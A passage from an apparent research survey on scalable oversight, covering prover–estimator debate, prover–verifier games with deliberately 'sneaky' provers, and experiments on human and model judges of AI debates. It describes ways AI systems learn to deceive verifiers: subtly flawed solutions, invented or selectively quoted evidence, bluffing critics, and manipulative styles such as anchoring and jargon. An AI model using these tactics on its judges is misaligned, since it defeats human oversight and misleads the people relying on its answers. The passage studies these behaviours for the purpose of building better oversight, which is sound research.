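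They do so by raising the stakes in each round, so that a small gain at the end outweighs anything the prover lost earlier because the estimator assigned its subclaims probabilities below 1. How steeply the stakes must rise depends on the argument's stability, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it. An argument is *ρ*-stable if an error of at most *ε* in the probability of each subclaim can change the probability of the conclusion by at most *ρ* times *ε*. For 100 necessary subclaims, *ρ* is 100, because errors of 1% in the probability of each can add up to an error of 100% in the probability of the conclusion. The stakes then have to rise a hundredfold from one round to the next.

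An estimator that learns to avoid losses will accept the honest argument, which leaves the prover with only the initial reward. In a debate with one round of splitting, that reward is 1/*ρ*² of the final stake, or 0.0001 in this case. A dishonest prover would get nothing, so honesty still earns more, but an advantage of 0.0001 would be hard to detect in training when a single bad bet loses 0.99.

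The honest prover's guaranteed reward is larger if the argument is split in half repeatedly instead of into 100 pieces at once. With 128 necessary claims, seven rounds of halving are enough, each split has a *ρ* of 2, and the guaranteed reward is 1/256 of the final stake. But a critic who chose branches at random would catch a single false claim in one debate out of 128, so the new protocol is no better than guessing for such arguments.

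Its advantage is in arguments that have more evidence than they need. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, where two thirds of the studies did. Serious flaws in up to a sixth of all the studies would not overturn the majority. Here *ρ* is 4 regardless of the number of studies, and with one round of splitting the honest prover is guaranteed at least a sixteenth of the final stake. A programmer could build a similarly robust case for code with many overlapping tests, so that the code still looks sound if a reviewer distrusts any one of them.

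Many correct arguments have no such slack. A mathematical proof fails if one step fails, and so does a plan in which every part has to work. The protocol rejects these honest arguments along with obfuscated ones, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the safe choice because the two kinds look the same. They suggest that future debates might require computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use the estimator for messier evidence.

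### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two parts. The first guarantees an honest prover a minimum reward, whatever the estimator does, if the prover's way of splitting the question is stable and the prover can answer every subclaim correctly. This last condition, called provability, rules out arguments that are true but beyond the prover's understanding.

The second part is that, for any prover strategy, some estimator limits the prover's average reward to roughly the honest minimum multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly. A prover that is right 60% of the time can therefore earn only about 60% as much as one that is always right. This part doesn't require stability or provability, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by choosing a fragile argument or one that nobody understands.

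Together, the two parts imply that the prover does best by answering correctly, provided that it commits to a strategy first and the estimator then finds a nearly perfect reply (a Stackelberg equilibrium). Guaranteeing that fewer than 5% of answers are wrong, with a *ρ* of 4 and one round of splitting, requires that stability and provability each fail on at most about 0.06% of questions. The guarantee holds only on average, so an individual debate can still reward a wrong answer.

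The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover. The amount is bounded, but the bound grows eightfold with each subclaim added to a round. Two or three subclaims are manageable, but 100 would be infeasible, which is another reason to split arguments gradually. The proof also lets the estimator consult the prover's own strategy, which is realistic if both are copies of one model but much less so if the prover is stronger.

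The theorem shows only that a good estimator exists, and this is the greatest gap between it and practice. The proof constructs one by starting with uninformative probabilities and correcting them wherever the prover could tell them apart from the truth. Each correction requires the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run the procedure. Ordinary training would have to find an equally good estimator from debate rewards alone. They recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update, so that the prover always learns against an estimator that has had time to adapt.

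The June 2025 preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition given above. The theorem also assumes that human judgements in the last round are correct, so a systematic human error there would reward the wrong side.

### A first attempt at training

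In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they believe is the first complete test of prover–estimator debate with trained language models. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator began as copies of the same small Llama model, with one billion parameters in the main runs and three or eight billion in others. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 checked the final claims in place of a human, with a majority vote over several checks.

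The models learned almost nothing. The one-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 0.6 with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's, by a standard measure of the distance between them. The larger models did no better. In one published debate from the three-billion-parameter run, the estimator gave probabilities close to 0.5 at every level, although it could read the passage. The prover's subclaims had also drifted from the claims they were supposed to support.

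Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, because rewards that favour honesty at equilibrium don't necessarily lead ordinary training to that equilibrium. This is a reasonable worry, given how the theorem constructs its estimator, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. By their own account, the models were small, the debates shallow and the reward signal noisy. The prover was updated only once for every five updates to the estimator, or about 20 times in a run of 100 iterations. Because the prover barely changed, the results can't show where the incentives would have led it.

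The rewards also differed from those in the theory. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match the checking model's verdicts on the subclaims, instead of having it compete with the prover for reward. This should have made the estimator's task easier, because a real debate wouldn't provide those verdicts, but it still didn't learn to judge subclaims reliably. The most likely explanation is that these models couldn't yet do the protocol's basic tasks of splitting a claim sensibly and estimating how likely each part is to be true.

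The experiment included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so it could not show whether the protocol defeats obfuscation. Guan and Hou propose to run that test last. They would first make sure the checking model's verdicts are consistent, then collect subclaims that are relevant to the claims above them, and train the estimator on those until its probabilities are accurate. After that, they would train the two models against each other and introduce long arguments with a single hidden error.

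## Training a deliberately deceptive prover to teach the verifier

Guan and Hou left hidden errors for last, but prover–verifier games include deliberate errors in training from the start. A large model learns to play both a helpful prover, which writes correct solutions, and a sneaky prover, which writes wrong ones. In both roles, it aims to write solutions that the verifier, a smaller model acting as the judge, will accept. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution. Unlike a critic, which answers the proposer, the sneaky prover never responds to the helpful prover. It supplies the examples of deception from which the verifier learns.

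### Why the verifier should commit first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) started with a single prover. The verifier answers a yes-or-no question that it can't settle alone, and earns reward for being right. The prover earns reward when the verifier says yes, even when the correct answer is no. Anil and colleagues wanted the verifier to have two properties from the theory of interactive proofs. Completeness means that some prover can always convince it when the true answer is yes, and soundness means that no prover can convince it when the answer is no.

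Whether the game rewards such a verifier depends on who chooses a strategy first. Suppose that half the true answers are yes and the prover commits first. The prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to yes. If the prover's messages reveal the truth, the verifier will confidently say no half the time, and the loss in those cases will be enormous. If the messages reveal nothing, the verifier can only guess and the loss is always −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, so the prover does best by sending nothing useful.

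If the verifier commits first, before it sees the question, it can adopt a rule such as accepting only evidence that it has checked. The prover's best response is then to supply real evidence whenever it exists. Anil and colleagues proved that, with this order of play, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols.

Anil and colleagues tested the game on toy problems with very small networks. In one, each image was a grid of 100 red and blue squares containing a plus sign, and the verifier had to determine whether the plus was blue after looking at only part of the grid. The prover learned to send the location of the blue plus if there was one, and otherwise that of the most convincing patch. They then froze the verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by searching directly for the most persuasive messages. The verifier's precision (the share of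 its yes answers that were right) was 1.0 under the first attack and 0.99 under the second. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover had a precision of 0 under both, presumably because its training never required it to check the prover's messages.

### One round of training

Three years later, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models from the GPT-4 family in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). Their main verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The training problems were grade-school mathematics questions from the GSM dataset and 100,000 similar ones written by ChatGPT. Half trained the prover and half trained the verifier.

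A mathematics problem has many possible answers, so the prover can't simply argue for yes. Kirchner and colleagues instead gave one model two roles and used the prompt to switch between them. The sneaky prompt asked for a subtle flaw that changed the answer, supposedly as a study aid. A round went as follows:

1. The researchers collected solutions from the initial prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct and half wrong.
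2. They trained a fresh copy of the verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than wrong solutions to the same problem.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the prover with reinforcement learning, assigning it the helpful or sneaky role at random for each problem.
4. They stopped when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones, and added the new solutions to the collection for the next round.

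In the third step, the reward depended on the role, on whether the final answer matched the key, and on how far the verifier's score was above the average for solutions to the same problem in the same role. If *d* is that difference, the rewards were:

| Solution | Helpful prover | Sneaky prover |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with an above-average score | +*d* | −*d* |
| Wrong, with an above-average score | −*d* | +*d* |
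| Any solution with an average or lower score | −1 | −1 |

The bottom row penalises the helpful prover for a correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing. This encourages clear writing, but it probably also discourages correct methods that the verifier can't follow.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, with a fixed penalty whenever the helpful prover was wrong or the sneaky prover was right. This reward worked less well. The two roles soon developed different styles, which let the verifier recognise wrong solutions without checking the mathematics. With the reward in the table, a very small classifier could tell the roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than chance throughout the last round.

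The verifier's size also mattered. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that poorly chosen training settings might explain both failures.

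### How well people could check the solutions

Training only for correct answers made the solutions much harder to read. The prover began solving each problem in several ways, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible, though its answers were still right. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that evaluators with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging those of a less optimised model.

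In Kirchner and colleagues' main human study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, and half of the solutions were. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements. The contractors became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions from later rounds. This improvement only brought their accuracy up to about the level they reached on the initial model's solutions, but by then the prover solved many more problems.

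Training for readability limited the prover's accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a prover trained only for correctness, and its accuracy improved only half as much during training.

The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. People judged them less accurately in later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot with 10 contractors, who had a minute per solution and worked through the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could have caused the decline, while improvement with practice might have hidden part of it.

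Examples show the deceptions becoming subtler. One problem says that Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. An early sneaky solution sets up the last step correctly but claims that 5 times 9 is 36. A later one makes Shawna 15 by multiplying Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, then multiplies 15 by 5 to get 75. Its arithmetic is all correct, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss the mistake.

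It is unclear how much the separate sneaky role contributed to readability. In another experiment, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a single prover only for convincing the verifier and retrained the verifier on the resulting mistakes. The verifier generally became harder to fool, but people didn't judge the solutions significantly better. That comparison also comes from the flawed pilot.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

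A model can solve a problem in whatever way works best if another model explains the solution afterwards. Kirchner and colleagues suggested this remedy for the legibility tax, and Kim and Lee (2026) tested it in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first trained a solver only for correctness and then froze it. A translator model then rewrote the solver's work for the verifier. A faithful translator had to keep the solver's answer, while a sneaky one had to argue convincingly for a wrong answer. When the solver was wrong, the faithful translator lost reward for making the answer look convincing.

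Kim and Lee used small, old models, Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translators and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. These are the results on 1,024 grade-school problems:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The accuracy loss almost disappeared, but the ordinary game might have been a weak baseline. Its prover had to write the finished proof without first working through the problem, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score.

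Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and their own example gives reason to doubt it. In the example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator states that 42 books went out yesterday, calculates 126 for today, and gives the answer as 168. The sneaky translator writes nearly the same text but gives the answer as 126. They describe the faithful version as getting straight to the point, but it leaves out the addition, the one step that would show a reader which answer is right. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns about this kind of gap, in which reasoning looks coherent at each point but skips a step that only a strong model can fill in.

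### Letting the verifier ask questions

In all of these games, the prover sends one message and the verifier can't reply. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that this limits what the verifier can check. In theory, a single message lets it settle problems in NP, while a conversation extends this to PSPACE, the same class as debate. Questioning two provers who can't communicate extends it to NEXP. Hammond and Adam-Day also show that Anil and colleagues' match between equilibria and sound protocols no longer holds once the provers and verifiers can use more strategies.

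Hammond and Adam-Day ran their practical test on computer code. They took human-written Python solutions to programming problems and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into half of them, typically by changing about seven characters. A GPT-4o-mini verifier exchanged messages with one or two GPT-4o provers, then decided whether a program was correct. The researchers fine-tuned the verifier and the provers over eight rounds on the conversations that had gone well. The two conversational methods improved the verifier's accuracy the most, by around 11% over a verifier trained alone.

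Some of that advantage may come from a poor baseline. The verifier trained alone initially rejected too many programs, and training only on its correct verdicts reinforced this tendency. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its verdicts with the true labels during training, it became much more accurate without any prover.

They also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases in which the verifier was wrong every time. This is a better measure of protection against deception than average accuracy, because a dishonest prover can concentrate on the cases where the verifier reliably fails. Most methods had considerably fewer such cases than the verifier alone, and questioning two provers had the fewest, but none eliminated them.

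### Misleading documents and misleading criticism

A prover can also deceive by leaving things out. In *Bounding Hallucinations*, Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to answer questions from documents retrieved by a search system. A helpful prover hid the words or sentences whose removal made the right answer more likely, and an adversarial prover hid those whose removal made a wrong answer more likely. The model wasn't told which prover had edited a document, and it could decline to answer. On misleading documents, the trained model gave wrong answers 25 to 60 percentage points less often than the untrained model and 2 to 50 points less often than a model with ordinary fine-tuning. On normal documents, it was as accurate as the fine-tuned model.

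Other researchers use deceptive roles to train the solver instead of the verifier. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025), a misleading critic tries to make a solver abandon a correct answer, and the solver learns to dismiss bad criticism and accept good criticism. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) describes a similar game in which a model learns to notice and repair corrupted reasoning. Such training might help a proposer withstand the bluffing critics that debate tends to produce, although neither method was designed for debate.

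### The need for correct answers

Kirchner and colleagues needed to know the correct answers both to train the verifier and to reward the prover. A developer who has those answers could instead train directly for correctness and get a more accurate model. Debate training doesn't require them, so it is the more natural choice for questions whose answers nobody knows.

The main reply is that readable writing and a robust verifier might carry over from questions with known answers to questions without them. Kirchner and colleagues hope so, particularly if training covers many subjects, but they used only one dataset and did not test whether this happens.

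Some tasks don't need human labels because a computer can check the answers. In *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (2025), one model writes puzzles about whether two programs behave alike, and is rewarded for misleading the model that has to solve them. It must also provide a solution that can be checked, such as an input on which the two programs give different outputs. Few of the open-ended tasks that need human judgement have solutions that a computer can check so easily.

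### Deceptions the verifier has never seen

No finite set of attacks can show that a verifier rejects every false solution. To test their verifier, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers solely to deceive it, using three different rewards. These attackers generally needed more training to fool verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack on a verifier from after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. But two of the three attacks kept working until round 4 against the smaller verifier, the size used in the human study.

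Kirchner and colleagues treat robustness as a matter of how much effort an attack takes, which increases with every extra training step. Developers can also keep adding successful deceptions to the verifier's training data. Training the verifier this way is a reasonable defence against provers of similar ability working on similar problems. But a stronger prover could find tricks that the sneaky one never tried, and flattery or selective evidence on an open-ended question may have little in common with an arithmetic error.

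Human evaluators also don't receive the verifier's training. If the pilot result holds, solutions that fool a verifier with more training are also harder for people to catch, so people would need help from the verifier or a critic. Kirchner and colleagues suggest training such critics on sneaky solutions.

### Creating a model that is good at misleading people

The helpful and sneaky provers in the OpenAI experiment shared the same weights, so anyone who could change the helpful model's prompt might be able to bring back the sneaky one. The helpful prover's accuracy also fell towards the end of each round, possibly because of the shared weights. Hammond and Adam-Day warn in their ethics statement that training powerful models to persuade, even if only to persuade other models, could lead to the manipulation of people.

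Developers could reduce the risk by using separate models and never releasing the sneaky one. Kirchner and colleagues' attack tests show that a sneaky prover can be trained on its own. Because only the collected solutions pass from one round to the next, a developer could also train a fresh prover, only in the helpful role, against the final verifier. Kirchner and colleagues do not report trying this. Deiseroth and colleagues avoid the problem because their adversary is a search procedure that hides text and does not learn to write. For the same reason, it can't teach a verifier to recognise invented claims.

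## How well human judges resist persuasion in AI debates

A verifier in a prover–verifier game is trained on many deceptive solutions. People who judge debates usually get no such training, and most debate experiments use a model as the judge instead. Experiments with human judges have found evidence that hearing both sides helps people find the truth, but also that a debater can persuade them of a false answer.

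### Debates about a text the judge has not read

In the earliest experiments, debate did not make human judges more accurate. In two 2022 papers, Parrish and colleagues gave people hard reading comprehension questions and short debates about the answers, with one turn per side in one paper and two in the other. Carro, Mester and colleagues point out in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that these debates were short and gave incomplete access to the information.

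*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported more success with debaters who could read and quote a story that the human judge could not see. Judges were right more often after a debate than after a consultancy, in which a single consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the errors in consultancies with human consultants arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who had read the same story could have brought up that evidence.

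*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters and again found that debate helped human judges. Quanta Magazine reported that model judges were right 76% of the time after debates between models optimised to persuade, and 54% of the time without a debate. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. According to a summary in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), more capable consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often.

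Comparisons with consultancy can make debate look better than it is, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, which few real models would do. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), an earlier paper from Google DeepMind, also tested "open consultancy", in which the consultant picks its own answer.

### What a verified quotation proves

In the experiments with hidden texts, the judge relied on verified quotations. When a debater quotes the text, a program searches for those exact words and marks the quotation as verified if it finds them, so a judge who can't see the text knows that the debater did not make the words up. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic against a weakened judge, and the critic invented quotations from the proposer's solution. The same check would have exposed it. The judge also has to pay attention to the marks, and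 Khan and colleagues found that model judges credited unverified quotations despite warnings.

Verifying quotations stops debaters from inventing them, but debaters can still mislead by quoting selectively. Suppose a story reads, "Ines swore that she had never met the captain. It was her third lie that morning." A debater can quote only the first sentence, and the quotation will pass the program's check. The judge learns the truth only if the opponent quotes the second sentence.

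The text must also be trustworthy, because the program checks only whether the quoted words appear in it. That check is enough in a reading test, where the story determines the correct answer. But a web page may be wrong, and a model could plant a sentence in its own work log and later quote it as verified. Many questions, such as whether a plan for an experiment is sound, have no text that answers them.

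These experiments have the same limitation as the training runs by Arnesen and colleagues, in which debaters could help just by quoting a text hidden from the judge. When the DeepMind researchers gave model judges questions with no hidden text, debate offered little benefit over letting the judge answer alone. It sometimes made judges less accurate, especially when the judge was the same model as the debaters or a much weaker one.

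### Debates about unfamiliar science

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published an experiment that had no hidden text and measured what people believed beforehand. They chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as exascale computing and lab-grown embryo models, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false statement was that it funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable.

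The analysis covers 507 people. Each first said which of two general claims they believed, for example that someone had developed supersonic aircraft or that no one ever had. This let the researchers balance the number of people who started with true and false beliefs about the topic. Participants then chose between two specific statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate and chose again.

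Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates, taking three turns each with at most 100 words per turn. The debaters had no source text to quote, and participants were told not to look anything up. In the supersonic debate, the debater arguing for the false statement insisted that research had never produced an aircraft that could reliably reach such speeds, while its opponent pointed to Concorde. In the consultancy, participants questioned a single copy of Claude instead.

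One group only read a debate. Two other groups read a debate and answered again before starting a discussion, so those answers provide two more tests of the effect of reading a debate.

| Group | People | Correct before | Correct after | Changed to the right answer | Changed to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
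| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, then discussion with models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

The main result is a rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple comparisons). But that group started well below 50%, and people who were guessing would tend to score closer to 50% on a second try. The other two groups gained 11 and 4 points, neither of which is significant alone. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 participants rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people changing to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. Chance is very unlikely to explain this, so debate probably helped, though by about ten points rather than sixteen.

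Consultancy made judges slightly less accurate and much more confident. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 in the group that only read a debate. After debates, confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of 85 or more raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75%, but discarded almost three quarters of all verdicts. A developer who filtered verdicts this way would also give debaters a reason to make judges feel certain, which the consultants did without improving accuracy.

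### Who changes their mind

Among people who only read a debate, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% for those with a mistaken view of the topic and from 62% to 70% for those with an accurate view. Neither change is statistically significant on its own, and those who started lower had more room to improve. Even after a debate, people with a mistaken view did worse than chance in every group.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found the reverse pattern for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate helped judges with mainstream views more (up to 15.2 points) than sceptics (4.7 points). Most people lived through the pandemic and may have had firmer opinions about it than about embryo models. If so, debate may correct loosely held mistakes more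 easily than firmly held ones. Michael and colleagues had warned that their results might not extend to political or ethical disputes, because their judges began with no strong opinions.

Carro and colleagues also suggest, without support from their data, that the benefit of a debate transfers to related questions. A further 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% before reading the debate and 58.4% after, but the test against chance gave p = 1.0 after correction for multiple comparisons, and the 95% confidence interval for the final score runs from 49% to 67%. Carro and colleagues point out that the final score almost matches the 57.6% scored by people tested on the question they had read about, but with groups this small, the true difference could be about 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other.

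### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues then combined the verdicts of people who had read the same debate, forming 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy went from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after, the highest any method reached with human judges. The gains after debate were significant for both methods (p = 0.028).

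These groups existed only in the analysis. Their votes are the same answers as in the table above, so they add no new evidence that debate works. They do suggest that a developer could get modestly more accurate judgments by asking three people instead of one. Three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time would produce a correct majority about 63% of the time, very close to the observed figure. Weighting the votes by confidence got only two more of the 72 groups right, and it was ahead by the same margin before anyone read a debate.

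Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy. When small groups of people talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Other participants exchanged short arguments with two language models, one assigned to each statement, and their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Average confidence rose by about five points in both cases. Consultancy also raised confidence.

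### Model judges of the same debates

Most debate training uses a model as the judge, so it matters whether models respond to debates as people do. Carro and colleagues tested eight. These are the results for six of them with no instructions about what to believe:

| Model judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
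| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's sharp decline are statistically significant. The five larger models were right far more often than people, both before and after the debates, although the paper's title could give the impression that people are better judges. These models probably knew most of the facts from their training data, so they had little to learn from a debate.

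The researchers put a true or false general belief into each model judge's prompt. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy barely changed on average, but it fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when the prompt contained a false belief, whereas human judges with false beliefs had become more accurate. This comparison with humans is weak because the prompt told the model both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise that view if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept its false belief might only have been following the first instruction.

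Carro and colleagues suspect that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not so weak that it can't evaluate their arguments. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to Opus 4.5 to benefit, and Gemma may be too far behind. They call the idea tentative, and they did not deliberately vary the gap in ability.

Combining model judges helped less than combining people. Voting among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 produced no significant gain, and neither did increasing the panel to seven. When three copies had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In discussions without a forced consensus, an outnumbered copy with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while an outnumbered copy with a wrong answer adopted the right one 17.7% of the time. Panels of seven drawn from different models improved during discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those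 judges also had different demographic personas, so the variety of models may not explain the improvement.

### Winning by style

Liu and colleagues, whose detective debates were discussed earlier in relation to speaking order, tested whether a debater's style could sway people regardless of who was right. Their experiment, also from October 2026, used four stories with known culprits. Judges read only a six-turn exchange, without the story, in which one model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

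For every story, Liu and colleagues prepared a plain debate and 16 altered ones, which makes 68 in total. In an altered debate, one side used one of these techniques:

- anchoring, which places favourable information where it will frame what follows
- verbosity, which makes the case longer and adds a supporting reason
- fallacies, such as a straw man or a false choice between two options
- jargon, which makes an argument sound technical or legal without adding substance

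The techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). A side that would win half its plain debates would win about 59% if it used a technique and about 41% if its opponent used one. The estimated shifts are 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None of these is significant on its own, and the experiment was too small to tell whether some techniques work better than others. Verbosity may not count as manipulation, because an extra reason can legitimately change a judge's mind.

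Liu and colleagues had already screened the manipulations behind the 8.6-point figure. Before showing an altered debate to people, they gave it to six model judges and regenerated it unless at least one judge shifted towards the manipulating side and none shifted away. Unscreened manipulations would probably have less effect. But training would also select for manipulations that work, using the actual judge's verdicts over many more attempts.

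The design also favoured the manipulator because Liu and colleagues altered one side's argument and rebuttal but left the other side's speeches exactly as they were in the plain debate. The opponent therefore never objected to the fallacy or explained the jargon, as it could have in a live debate. Exposing such tricks is the main reason for having an opponent. The experiment shows that people are susceptible to these techniques when nobody points them out, but it doesn't show how much of the effect would remain if the opponent replied.

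Few people noticed the manipulation unaided. After giving their verdicts, 88 participants correctly identified the side that had used it. They had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, but people might also be more likely to see bias in a side they have just voted against.

Participants were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, although the stories also differed between the two orders. Among those who explained their verdicts, people who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This may be useful for training judges, but nobody has shown that telling people to look at physical evidence would make them more accurate.

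### When truth and manipulation both pay

Debate can improve people's judgement on average and still reward manipulation, because a debater can tell the truth manipulatively. The table below combines the two experiments by assuming that the truthful side wins a plain debate 59% of the time and that a manipulative style adds 9 points to a debater's chance of winning. These figures come from different tasks, so the table is only an illustration.

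| | False side argues plainly | False side manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful side argues plainly | 59% | 50% |
| Truthful side manipulates | 68% | 59% |

Each side gains nine points by manipulating, whatever the other does, so training would push both towards manipulation. Once both manipulate, the truthful side again wins 59% of the time. Someone who measured only the accuracy of the verdicts would therefore not notice that the models had learned to manipulate, which they could also do to people when no opponent was present.

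In this example, the true case keeps its advantage only if manipulation helps both sides about equally. If manipulation added nine points more to the false case than to the true one, the judge would do no better than chance. That is possible, since a debater with weak evidence has more to gain from distracting the judge. The main analysis by Liu and colleagues does not show which side manipulation helps more, because it combines manipulation that favors the debater accusing the culprit with manipulation that favors the debater accusing the innocent suspect.

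Neither experiment trained debaters against human judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for statements the researchers had written, so it never searched for the falsehood people find hardest to reject. It may also have argued less well for the false statements. Carro and colleagues had earlier reported that models are more persuasive when they defend what they already believe, and training a model to win from either side could remove that disadvantage. The manipulations in the detective debates came from written instructions and were not tailored to individual judges.

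Both experiments also restricted the debaters with fixed turns and either a strict word limit or an instruction not to invent facts. Barnes and colleagues had found free-form debates between people unreliable. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study that less restricted kind of debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

The closest evidence on how sustained optimisation would affect human judges in debates comes from other settings. Wen and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF made people much worse at spotting wrong answers, but their models had no opponent. Kenton and colleagues trained opponents against each other, and the critic learned to bluff, but the judge was a model. To test the effect directly, researchers would have to reward debaters using people's verdicts, or a reward model fitted to those verdicts, and then test the debaters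 on new people with questions whose answers are known.

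## Better judges: training, juries and avoiding known errors

In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, a manipulative style moved people's verdicts about nine points towards the side that used it. Developers can try to stop debaters from arguing that way or to make the judge harder to sway. How to improve the judge depends on whether its errors are random or systematic.

### Errors that training can find

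Suppose a tired human judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 30% of solutions. The judge accepts 70% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, so correct solutions still receive more reward on average and training still favours them. Repeating the judgement, or asking several tired people, brings the average verdict closer to the truth.

A second judge correctly grades 99% of a model's early solutions but accepts anything that ends with a convincing fake check of the answer. The model almost never writes fake checks at first, so this judge looks much better than the tired one. But a fake check always earns full reward, so training makes fake checks common. Once every solution has one, right and wrong answers earn the same reward. Asking this judge again doesn't help, because it gives the same verdict.

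A judge's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how accurate the judge will remain. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased and context-dependent judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision. They argue that researchers have studied these judgements remarkably little, although every stage of alignment training relies on them.

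### Juries whose members share a mistake

The classic case for juries, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, assumes that jurors make mistakes independently. If each of *N* jurors (an odd number) is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

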